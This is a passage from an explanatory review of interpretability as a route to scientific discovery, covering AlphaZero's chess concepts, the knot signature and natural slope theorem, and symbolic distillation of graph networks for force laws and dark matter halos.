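A player can miss a move despite knowing the concept behind it. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, argues this about the bishop puzzle. Players often see a familiar idea on the board but reject it because they overlook a critical move several steps later, and AlphaZero calculates far better than they do. This is one blogger's opinion, but it fits the example. Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is an old idea and that the potentially new part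 is the queen sacrifice, which a player has to calculate.

### A concept, or AlphaZero's style?

Some of the answers counted as wrong were reasonable chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign, but Schut and colleagues did not require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives, since this would have left mostly short tactical puzzles. In one endgame that was heading for a draw anyway, AlphaZero chose one rook move while the grandmaster preferred a different rook move or a king move. The preprint lists this puzzle as a shortcoming of the method. In another drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because it gives a human opponent no chance to go wrong.

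Schut and colleagues checked AlphaZero's evaluations of the puzzles by having the program play the positions out against itself. The puzzles, their solutions and the check on those solutions therefore all came from AlphaZero. A different engine, such as Stockfish, would have provided a more independent check.

The larger problem is that there was no control group. Nobody took the later test without a lesson, or after a lesson on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle, or from learning AlphaZero's general habits. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The preprint adds that it does not prioritize winning quickly. A player who noticed these habits in a dozen solved puzzles could do better on the next dozen without learning what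 distinguishes one concept from another.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, but they reply that top players do this routinely and are arguably harder to prime than weaker ones. This reply has some force against priming, but less against the possibility that players learned AlphaZero's style. World-class players study their opponents' habits as part of their work, and they may be unusually quick to pick up AlphaZero's.

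During the lesson, the players saw moves and variations, which any chess engine can produce. The concept vectors only determined which positions they saw. A fair test of the vectors would compare these players with others who spent the same amount of time on equally hard AlphaZero positions chosen without the vectors. Schut and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for the student networks but not for people, so the study does not show whether looking inside the network helped.

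The study did not test what the players remembered later or measure whether they won more games. The next steps Schut and colleagues suggest include a larger study, more time for the players, and sessions in which a player can try a move and see AlphaZero's response. Another group could not rerun the whole project, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But the article's supplement contains all the puzzles, so anyone could check the answers with another engine or repeat the lessons with a control group. They could also try the search for concepts on Leela, which is open source.

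The new concepts reach level 2, because both the student networks and the grandmasters improved on positions they had not seen. They do not reach level 3, because those positions came from the same program's games. The lessons were an experiment, but they had no control group, so they are not enough for level 4.

### Learning from the moves alone

People were learning from chess engines long before anyone examined the engines' internals. For example, players who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advances the pawn at the edge of the board toward a castled king. Since players can already learn this much from the games, they need to learn something from a method that reads activations that they would not get from the moves.

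The best evidence on ordinary study comes from Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

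Unlike the chess study, this evidence comes from real games played over several years, and obtaining it did not require looking inside a network. However, a program again graded the moves, and a before-and-after comparison of a whole profession cannot rule out other causes. The data also do not show whether players understood the new moves or memorised them.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also work from an engine's outputs, and they try to turn those outputs into explicit rules. In their method, BinProp, a language model proposes a motif, which is a short program that returns true or false for any board. BinProp then tests the motif $f$ on 100,000 positions that favour the player to move (the set $W$) and 100,000 that favour the opponent (the set $L$), and calculates

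$$\Delta(f)=\Pr[f=1\mid W]-\Pr[f=1\mid L]$$

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the first set and 5.5% of the second, so $\Delta$ is 0.56. BinProp keeps a motif if $\Delta$ is above 0.01 and the motif does not overlap too much with a stronger one it already has. After 100 proposals, it had between 11 and 44 motifs, depending on the language model. To explain why an engine prefers one move to another, BinProp picks the motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the weaker one.

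A rule can pass such a comparison by accident. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positions after a good move from those after a weaker one, but the pawn has little to do with why the move is good. They therefore test each motif on 24 unseen positions. Eight follow from the better move, eight follow from the weaker move, and eight are near misses, where the player makes the better move and then throws the advantage away. The motif's generalisation score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. The pawn rule fails because the pawn is also on d6 in the near misses.

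Press and Golubev tested eight language models. When they asked the models directly for motifs, average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. With BinProp, every model improved, and average scores ranged from 17% to 30%. Anthropic's Fable 5 went from the lowest direct score (3.1%) to the highest BinProp score (29.6%). BinProp also improved all eight models' scores in Go.

These scores are useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on their own. A rule that answered at random on every board would average about 35%, higher than any of the methods scored. Real motifs do worse because they tend to give the same answer on a whole group of similar boards, and a motif that is wrong on all eight near misses scores zero.

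Press and Golubev also compared BinProp with an earlier method that uses a network's activations. It probes Leela for 21 known chess concepts and passes the five most relevant ones to a language model, which writes a commentary. With Fable 5, this method scored 5.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model first had to translate the commentary into programs, whereas BinProp's motifs are already programs. Still, the result suggests that access to activations does not by itself lead to better explanations.

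Fifteen titled players then judged pairs of explanations for why one position was better than another. They preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true rate could be 50%. The study measured which explanations players preferred, not whether they learned from them.

Many of BinProp's motifs are familiar ideas, such as a lead in material or having both bishops. A few are odd, such as one that counts only the material in a central block of squares and another that compares how many of each side's legal moves would risk losing the piece that moves. Because a language model writes the motifs, they probably stay close to ideas that people have already put into words. A concept vector could in principle capture an idea that nobody has named, but anyone can read a motif, run it on a million games and look for exceptions.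 BinProp's motifs are at level 2 as claims about chess, since they have some success on unseen positions, but Stockfish's evaluations determine which of those positions are good. Press and Golubev do not claim that the engine itself uses these motifs. Their near misses would also be a good test for concept vectors, which could easily pick up accidental features of the positions they came from.

### Teaching through conversation

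AlphaZero cannot answer questions, so the grandmasters had to work out its reasons from lists of moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should teach people through dialogue. In agentic interpretability, a language model takes the initiative in explaining itself during a conversation and keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused. Been Kim, the paper's lead author, also worked on the chess study.

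One of their examples is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and then introduce a new concept at the right level, set puzzles on it and answer questions. The concept would get an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", because, as Schut and colleagues also say, any description in ordinary chess language will make a new idea sound like an old one.

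Kim and colleagues did not test this proposal. They point out that models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior, and that such lessons would be hard to evaluate because each one would differ depending on the learner's replies. A fluent tutor could also explain a move convincingly with reasons unrelated to why AlphaZero chose it. Players might improve anyway because they had received more coaching.

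Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to measure whether someone has learned a concept. If researchers can calculate the concept's value for new examples, they can ask the learner to predict it. Otherwise, they can measure performance at the task, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating rises. The prediction test would suit the concepts from AlphaZero, because each concept's vector can be used to score any line of play. A grandmaster who had learned a concept should be able to pick out the positions that illustrate it from a mixture of equally hard AlphaZero puzzles, while one who had only absorbed AlphaZero's style should do no better than chance.

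## From a trained network to a theorem about knots

Nobody has managed to put AlphaZero's new concepts into words, and the checks on them relied on AlphaZero itself. But if a network leads mathematicians to a pattern they can state exactly, they can try to prove it, and the proof does not depend on the network. Davies, Veličković and colleagues from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney did this for knots in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021).

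### Two kinds of number for one knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two knots are the same if one can be pulled into the shape of the other without cutting the string. It is often hard to tell whether two knots are the same, so mathematicians use invariants, which are quantities that don't change when a knot is pulled into a different shape.

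Some invariants are algebraic. One of these, the signature $\sigma(K)$, starts from a surface whose edge is the knot $K$, like a soap film on a bent wire. Mathematicians choose a set of basic loops on the surface, push a copy of each loop slightly off it, and record in a matrix $V$ how often each loop winds around each copy. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of $V+V^T$ minus the number of negative ones. For one version of the trefoil, the simplest knot that cannot be undone,

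$$V=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V+V^T=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. A knot's signature is always even, and taking the knot's mirror image reverses the signature's sign. If a surface in four-dimensional space has the knot as its edge, it needs at least $|\sigma(K)|/2$ handles.

Other invariants are geometric and come from the space that remains when the knot is removed. For most knots, this space has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, in which it curves everywhere like a saddle. Because the geometry is unique, the volume of the space, $\text{vol}(K)$, is an invariant of the knot.

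More geometric invariants come from thickening the knot into a tube until the tube touches itself. The tube's surface is flat in this geometry, so cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitudinal translation $\lambda$, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridional translation $\mu$, goes once around the tube. With $\lambda$ along the horizontal axis, $\mu$ is a complex number whose real part, $\text{Re}(\mu)$, measures how far the parallelogram leans.

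Mathematicians derive these two kinds of invariant in very different ways, and a connection would let them use results about one to answer questions about the other. They already suspected some connections. According to the volume conjecture, for example, a family of algebraic invariants determines a knot's volume. But they knew of no connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

### From 78% accuracy to the natural slope

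Davies and colleagues used the program SnapPy to compute invariants for about 1.7 million knots from a census and about a million random ones. They then trained a network with three inner layers of 300 units each to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for chance. Every wrong answer was off by exactly 2, the gap between neighboring possible values.

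This suggested that the geometry contains information about the signature, but not where. To find out, Davies and colleagues used gradient attribution, and gave each input $x_i$ the score

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $L$ is the network's error on one knot and $\mathcal X$ is the set of knots. Three numbers stood out: $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$. A new network that received only these three was about as accurate as the original.

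The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K)=\text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)=\frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

If you start on a meridian (a loop around the tube) and walk along the tube at right angles to it until you meet it again, you have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope alone gives as much predictive power as the network got from the geometry.

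The signature is roughly half the slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, gives the measurements $\lambda=27.72$ and $\mu=-1.28+0.51i$ for a knot called 12a52. Its slope is −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, which rounds to −10, the nearest even number, but the signature is −8. For the stevedore knot, whose slope is 1.83, the same calculation gives the correct signature, 0.

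### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

The team first conjectured that, for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\text{vol}(K)+c_2$$

Several large datasets of different kinds of knot supported this. But the mathematicians suspected it might fail for certain unusual knots, so they generated about 36,000 of them from braids and found counterexamples.

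The companion paper explains why the first conjecture fails. Adding $q$ full twists to three strands that run in the same direction in a suitable knot changes the slope by about $-9q$ and twice the signature by about $-8q$, so the gap between them grows roughly in proportion to $q$. But the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants can work for every $q$. These heavily twisted knots are apparently rare in a census or a random sample. In a field without proofs or such precise ways to build counterexamples, the conjecture might well have survived, with millions of cases in its favour.

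The corrected version uses another invariant that had scored fairly highly in the attribution, the injectivity radius $\text{inj}(K)$. This is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that cannot be shrunk to a point, and heavy twisting creates such a loop. The team proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le \frac{c\,\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

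The proof divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra, using at most a constant times $\text{vol}(K)/\text{inj}(K)^3$ of them. Inside this division, the mathematicians build a surface $F$ with the knot as its edge. They choose it so that the way it meets the tube corresponds to $n$, an even number within 1 of the slope. An older theorem, by Gordon and Litherland, gives the signature from any such surface:

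$$\sigma(K)=\sigma(G_F)+\frac{n}{2}$$

Here $G_F$ is a matrix of winding numbers for loops on $F$, and $\sigma(G_F)$ is again the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. So $2\sigma(K)$ differs from the slope by at most $2|\sigma(G_F)|+1$. A surface made from few tetrahedra has few independent loops, so $G_F$ is small, which gives the inequality.

The theorem shows that a single constant $c$ works for all of the infinitely many hyperbolic knots, but it doesn't specify the constant. Working through the proof's estimates gives a value of about a trillion, because they use a very loose upper bound on the number of tetrahedra. With a constant that large, the theorem excludes nothing for the knots in the datasets. The much closer fit on ordinary knots is still an observation. No knot in the datasets required a $c$ above about 0.234, and the team conjectures that 0.3 is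 always enough.

A second theorem gives a bound that doesn't depend on the injectivity radius. It corrects the slope for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times, and the corrected slope differs from twice the signature by at most a constant times the volume. Davies and colleagues also conjecture that, for nearly all knots with many crossings, the gap between the uncorrected slope and twice the signature grows no faster than the square root of the volume.

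The paper applies the results to surgery, in which mathematicians remove a tube around a knot and glue it back differently to make a new space. Each way of gluing corresponds to a fraction. Most fractions give a hyperbolic space, and the theorem limits how far the exceptions can lie from $-2\sigma(K)$. For the well-known (−2,3,7) pretzel knot, $-2\sigma(K)$ is 16, the negative of the slope is about 18.2, and the exceptions that the paper lists run from 16 to 20.

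### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

DeepMind (2021) announced that its model had revealed the link between signature and geometry, and that attribution had guided Marc Lackenby, one of the Oxford mathematicians, to the natural slope. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) thought such claims were overstated. He broke the project into eleven steps and found that machine learning was used in only two, reaching 78% accuracy and reducing the inputs to three. People chose the invariants, devised the slope, suspected the counterexamples, corrected the conjecture and proved it. The invariants were computed by specialised software without any AI, which Davis thought was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network.

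This account of who did what seems accurate. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* overstates the network's role when it says the network "effectively conjectured" that the slope is about twice the signature. The network predicted a signature for each knot, and attribution ranked the inputs, but neither output contained the slope.

Davis also argued that the network was the wrong tool. He saw no reason to use some 200,000 parameters for a problem with about a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples. He thought conventional statistics or a support vector machine (an older machine-learning method) would have suited the problem better. The companion paper partly supports him. According to one passage, machine learning provided the first clue, a relationship between the signature and $\text{Re}(\mu)$. But another passage describes initial scatter plots of several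 invariants, in which this same pair had the strongest correlation. If the plots came first, the network only identified the other two relevant inputs.

But Davis did not run the simpler analysis, and its simplest version would probably have missed part of the answer. Taking a knot's mirror image reverses the signs of $\sigma(K)$ and $\text{Re}(\mu)$ but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. In a sample with equal numbers of knots and mirror images, the signature therefore has no linear correlation with $\lambda$, even though the slope is proportional to $\lambda$. A linear regression on the original inputs could have found $\text{Re}(\mu)$, but finding $\lambda$ would have required a method that allows for products of inputs. Such methods existed long before deep learning, so this only slightly weakens Davis's point.

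*KAN* (2024) supports his point about the size of the network. It introduced a type of network that learns a separate curve for each connection, which people can inspect directly. A network of this type with about 200 parameters predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy. The paper also reports unpublished work by another group, which reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters. A standard linear classifier with the same 17 inputs and 14 possible signatures would need about 250 parameters.

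*KAN* also tried to automate the step from the three numbers to a formula. On its data, the natural slope gave 83.1% accuracy. One automatically found formula scored 84.0%, but it was a long combination of sines, tangents and exponentials. The researchers found a formula resembling the slope, with 82.8% accuracy, only by assuming in advance that the answer was one polynomial divided by another. The mathematicians used the slope's geometric meaning to build the surface in their proof, and it is hard to see how they could have used the long formula.

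The Nature paper, published nine days before Davis's review, partly answers his criticism. Davies and colleagues accept that traditional methods can find simple relationships, but argue that networks are useful when the inputs are numerous or complicated, as with large graphs. This argument is a poor defence of the knot result but a good one of the paper's other result, which concerns pairs of permutations. Each pair has a short polynomial and a graph, which had up to 362,880 nodes in the team's examples. A conjecture then 40 years old holds that the graph alone determines the polynomial.

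A network learned to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph. Attribution then showed that its predictions relied unusually often on edges that represent swaps involving the first or last position, even though the network never received the edges' labels. This unexpected pattern led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph, and they proved that every graph has at least one such split from which a formula gives the polynomial. They have not proved that every such split works, which would settle the conjecture, but every split did work in the roughly three million graphs they checked. Davis agrees that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here.

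### What the proof confirms

The theorem about knots is at level 4. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses this case as an example of how researchers can make justified discoveries with a network they do not understand. The proof of the theorem does not depend on accepting that the network has found a connection. The conjecture that 0.3 is a large enough constant is only at level 2, because it rests on datasets that the same team generated with the same software.

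Nobody has shown that the network computes the slope, so level 1 is not established. A linear model on the slope matches the network's accuracy, but the two could be wrong about different knots. The attribution is also not entirely stable. *KAN* found that the signature depends mostly on the real part of $\mu$, and reports that the original attribution ranked the imaginary part first. In its own tests, the real part alone gave 65.0% accuracy and the imaginary part alone gave 43.8%. The order did no harm here because the mathematicians needed all three numbers, but it could mislead researchers who have no proof to check it against.

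Other groups have repeated the machine-learning step, which puts the choice of variables at level 5. *CVKAN* (2025), using a complex-valued version of the same type of network, again found $\mu$ and $\lambda$ most relevant. It used about 240,000 of the original team's knots to test the network, not to learn more about knots. *KAN* also searched the data for relationships between any of the invariants and found only known ones. Grünbaum (2022), in *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning*, extended the approach to other pairs of invariants, using linear regression alongside deep networks, and reported further connections. Those further connections are empirical patterns, as the link between signature and slope was before it was proved.

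## Turning parts of a trained network into equations

In the knot project, attribution identified three numbers, and the mathematicians worked out how to combine them themselves. In symbolic distillation, a program does that step. Researchers record the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one part of it, and run symbolic regression on this data. They can then replace the network with the resulting formula. Most of the successes so far are in physics, where researchers often have good reason to expect that a short formula exists.

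### Why the search needs smaller problems

A symbolic regression program builds formulas from variables, constants and a list of permitted operations. PySR, a widely used open-source program by Miles Cranmer, does this by imitating evolution. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how it works. PySR starts with several separate populations of formulas. It draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and tends to pick the fittest, where fitness rewards both accuracy and brevity. It then modifies a copy of that formula, for example by changing an addition to a multiplication or by swapping a piece with another formula. Every so often it simplifies the formulas, adjusts their constants and moves some of them to another population. At the end, it returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

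Researchers can run such a program directly on their data when there are only a few inputs. Schmidt and Lipson did this in 2009 to recover conservation relations from motion data, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. But the number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Eight particles in three dimensions, for example, have 48 position and velocity coordinates, not counting masses and charges. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists this rapid growth among the field's continuing problems.

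Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, use a made-up example to show how a network can help. An outcome $z$ depends on 100 time steps, with five measurements $x_j$ at each:

$$z=f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big)$$

Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for $f$ and a billion for $g$. The data contain $z$ and the measurements but not the values of $g$, so a program has to test the formulas in pairs, and there are $10^{18}$ pairs. If a network has already learned $f$ and $g$ as separate parts, researchers can record the numbers that pass between them and search for each formula separately, which leaves two billion formulas to test in total.

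### A network in the shape of Newton's laws

For systems of particles, Cranmer and colleagues used a graph neural network, which treats each particle as a node and links it to the others. It computes

$$e_{ij}=\phi^e(v_i,v_j),\qquad \bar e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij},\qquad \hat a_i=\phi^v(v_i,\bar e_i)$$

Here $v_i$ lists the position, velocity, mass and charge of particle $i$, and $\phi^e$ and $\phi^v$ are small ordinary networks. For each pair of particles, $\phi^e$ computes a message $e_{ij}$. The full network adds up the messages that reach particle $i$, and $\phi^v$ turns the total into a predicted acceleration $\hat a_i$. These steps match Newton's account, in which each of the other particles exerts a force, the forces add up, and the acceleration is the total divided by the mass. But nothing requires the messages to be forces. In the unconstrained version, each message is a list of 100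 numbers with no assigned meaning.

To shrink the messages, the researchers added a sparsity penalty to the training goal, as in a sparse autoencoder. Apart from a tiny penalty on the network's weights, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|a_i-\hat a_i|+\frac{0.01}{N_e}\sum_{i\ne j}\|e_{ij}\|_1$$

where $N$ is the number of particles and $N_e$ the number of messages. The network should then keep only as many entries per message as it needs, which is two for forces in two dimensions.

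There is a short argument that what survives should be the force in disguise. Leave the masses aside, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, $\phi^v$ has to turn a single message into a single force, so $\phi^v(e_1)=f_1$. With two neighbours, it has to turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces:

$$\phi^v(e_1+e_2)=f_1+f_2=\phi^v(e_1)+\phi^v(e_2)$$

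A function that behaves this way for all messages is linear. If a message has as many entries as a force, and $\phi^v$ can be inverted, then each message is a linear transformation of the true force, such as a rotation or a stretch. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this study, contains the same idea.

Cranmer and colleagues tested the method on simulations of four or eight particles under known force laws. They compared the sparsity penalty with three alternatives: no constraint, a "bottleneck" that allows exactly two or three entries per message, and a penalty that pulls the messages toward random noise. They then fitted the strongest entries with a combination of the true force components. For springs and for a force that falls off with distance $r$ as $1/r$, the fit was almost perfect under both the bottleneck and the sparsity penalty ($R^2$ of at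 least 0.995). Without a constraint, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.036.

Electric charges were an exception. In three dimensions, the network with the sparsity penalty scored 0.002, so its strongest entries had almost no linear relation to the force. Yet it predicted accelerations slightly better than the bottleneck network (error of 0.94 against 0.99), whose messages matched the force with a score of 0.980. One network can therefore predict particle motion as well as another without containing the force in a form that researchers can read.

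### One force law, from messages to formula

With a $1/r$ force in two dimensions, particle 2 exerts a force on particle 1 proportional to $m_1m_2(\Delta x,\Delta y)/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. If the method works, the regression should return some combination of $\Delta x/r^2$ and $\Delta y/r^2$.

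The researchers took 5,000 examples of the strongest message entry from the bottleneck network. They gave the regression program the masses, the charges, $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$. To choose from the list of formulas it returned, they calculated

$$\text{score}=-\frac{\ln \text{MAE}_{c}-\ln \text{MAE}_{c'}}{c-c'}$$

MAE is the formula's average absolute error, $c$ is its complexity (a count of its variables, constants and operations, with extra weight for functions such as exponentials), and $c'$ is the complexity of the next simpler formula on the list. The rule picks the formula that gives the largest proportional drop in error per unit of added complexity. The table shows part of the list, with scores calculated from the published errors.

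| Complexity | Formula for the message entry | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $-34.8\,\Delta x/r^2$ | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x/r^2$ | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | $(\Delta y-15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | $(10.7\,\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | $(4.55\,m_2\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2-0.238$ | 0.42 | 0.05 |

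The best formula, at complexity 16, has the right form. It gives the pull of particle 2 along one slanted direction, with an arbitrary scale.

The formula omits $m_1$, the mass of the particle that feels the force. Tan and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the experiment. They explain that the network only has to predict the acceleration correctly, and $m_1$ cancels out of the acceleration. The predictions are the same whether the messages are forces that $\phi^v$ later divides by $m_1$ or accelerations from the start. Someone who did not already know Newton's laws could not tell from this formula that the force depends on both masses.

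The rule does less well on the $1/r^2$ force. Applied to the published errors, it narrowly selects $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$, which scores 0.44. A longer formula that also contains $\Delta x$ scores 0.42, although its error is almost nine times smaller. Both formulas have the right power of the distance, but the selected one leaves out the $\Delta x$ direction. A person looking at the whole list would probably choose the longer one.

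Across four force laws, each in two and three dimensions, the regression recovered the right form in all eight cases with the bottleneck, six with the sparsity penalty, four with the noise penalty, and none without a constraint. The bottleneck was the most reliable, but it requires knowing the number of dimensions in advance. These are rediscoveries, and they reach levels 1 and 2 because the formulas describe what the message network computes and the networks also predicted well on newly generated simulations.

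### How much did the architecture already know?

*Subspace Graph Physics* (Haeri, 2021) lists the physical assumptions built into a network of this kind: particles interact in pairs, their effects add up, and one rule covers every pair. The researchers supplied these large parts of Newtonian mechanics, so the network only had to find how the force depends on distance, mass and charge.

The assumptions are correct for gravity but not for many materials, where the force between two atoms depends on the position of a third. A graph network might still predict such a system fairly well with a more complicated $\phi^v$, but the argument that messages are forces would no longer hold.

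The architecture also determines which description the regression returns. Cranmer and colleagues built another version that adds up energies instead of forces and trained it on the same simulations. For charged particles, the regression returned a potential energy of $0.0019\,q_1q_2/r$, apart from terms that do not affect the motion. Physicists use both descriptions and can convert one into the other, but here the network's designers chose between them.

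To test whether the network was needed, the researchers ran Eureqa, an older symbolic regression program, directly on simulations of six particles under a $1/r^2$ force. The search converged on a formula that fitted poorly and made no physical sense. Its expression for particle 2's horizontal acceleration does not include that particle's position.

This comparison put direct search at an unnecessary disadvantage. The direct run received the separate features of every particle, while the runs on the messages received $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$ ready-made. A fairer test would give direct search those same variables, keep the assumption that accelerations are sums over pairs, and search for the formula for one pair. For the force laws in this study, that might well have worked without a neural network. AI Feynman, another program that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes, splits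 problems up by other means, including checks for symmetries and separable variables. The network should be useful when researchers know that a sum is involved but don't know which terms to add or what happens to the total afterwards.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a case of that sort, in which nobody knew the answer. Most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which collects in clumps called halos, and galaxies form inside them. The task was to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. The target is the overdensity,

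$$\delta=\frac{\rho-\langle\rho\rangle}{\langle\rho\rangle}$$

where $\rho$ is the smoothed density at the halo's centre and $\langle\rho\rangle$ is the average density.

The data came from one run of Quijote, a public set of dark matter simulations, at the time step that represents the present day. It contains 215,854 halos. The researchers linked all halos within 50 distance units of each other (a unit is about 3 million light years), which gave some 30 million links, and trained a graph network with the sparsity penalty. Of the 100 message entries, 99 shrank to practically nothing. Symbolic regression on the remaining entry and on $\phi^v$ then gave

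$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_i$ is its position, and the researchers refitted the seven constants to the simulation data. The formula's average error is 0.0882. For comparison, they wrote a formula by hand that adds up the mass within 20 distance units, and its error is 0.121. Guessing the same value for every halo gives 0.421. A variant that uses speeds instead of masses, which may be easier to observe, scores 0.120.

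Cranmer and colleagues interpret the sum as giving nearer halos more weight, but the fitted constants make the weight drop sharply around a certain distance. With $C_7=20.3$, a neighbour 10% inside that distance gets 89% of the full weight, and one 10% outside it gets 13%. So the formula, like the handmade one, mostly adds up the mass inside a sphere, though with a soft edge and a fitted radius. The handmade formula had three constants and a radius fixed at 20, so some of the improvement may come from adjusting the radius. The target is also a smoothed density, a kind of average of the matter near a point, so part of the formula may describe the smoothing more than any physics of halos. The division by a term that grows with the halo's own mass is harder to explain in either of these ways, and the researchers left its interpretation to a later study.

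To test the approach on halos unlike those in the training data, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with $\delta$ above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and again distilled the network into a formula. The regression returned a formula of the same form, with nearly the same constants.

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the denser halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
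| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula inside its training range and much less accurate outside it. This is good evidence that the formula captures something more general than the network's fit. The evidence would be stronger with a result for the handmade formula on the same halos, since any short formula might lose accuracy gradually. The denser halos also come from the same simulation, so they share its code and cosmic history. The formula is therefore at level 2, and the paper's description of it as a "new law for cosmological dark matter" is premature.

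### What cosmologists did with it

No published work seems to have tested this formula on other simulations or on observed galaxies, but cosmologists have adopted the method. For example, *Modeling assembly bias with machine learning and symbolic regression* (2020) applies symbolic regression to a related question about halos and cites the earlier graph-network work.

The most thorough reuse is by Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_{\rm m}$ from halo and galaxy catalogues*. They mention the overdensity result as an earlier success, but they trained their graph network to infer $\Omega_{\rm m}$, the share of the universe's energy density that consists of matter. The network infers it from the positions and speeds of halos in 1,000 simulations, each with a different value between 0.1 and 0.5. They kept the network's messages small so that symbolic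 regression could handle them, then fitted a formula to each part of the network.

Shao and colleagues tested the result on simulations from six different gravity codes, five of which were not used in training. The network inferred $\Omega_{\rm m}$ to within about 6%, and the formulas were about as accurate. After the researchers adjusted one constant, the formulas also worked on simulated galaxies from five other codes, which model gas, star formation and black holes in different ways. Judging by the formulas, the network relied on the relative speeds of halos about 1.35 megaparsecs apart (some 4 million light years, before a standard correction for the expansion rate). Cosmologists had already used relative speeds to estimate $\Omega_{\rm m}$, so this is at least a plausible source of information.

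This takes the result to level 3 within simulations, and the overdensity formula lacks it. The codes calculate gravity differently but share the same theory of it, so a mistake in the theory would go unnoticed. A constant in the formula for halos also had to be adjusted for galaxies. The people involved overlap too, since co-author Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro led the Quijote simulations and had helped Cranmer and colleagues with their dataset.

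### SymTorch

Until recently, anyone who wanted to distill a network had to write much of the code themselves. SymTorch, which Tan and colleagues released in 2026, automates the process. A user marks any part of a network written in PyTorch, a standard programming library. SymTorch records the part's inputs and outputs, passes them to PySR, and can replace the part with the chosen formula. The rest of the network can then continue training.

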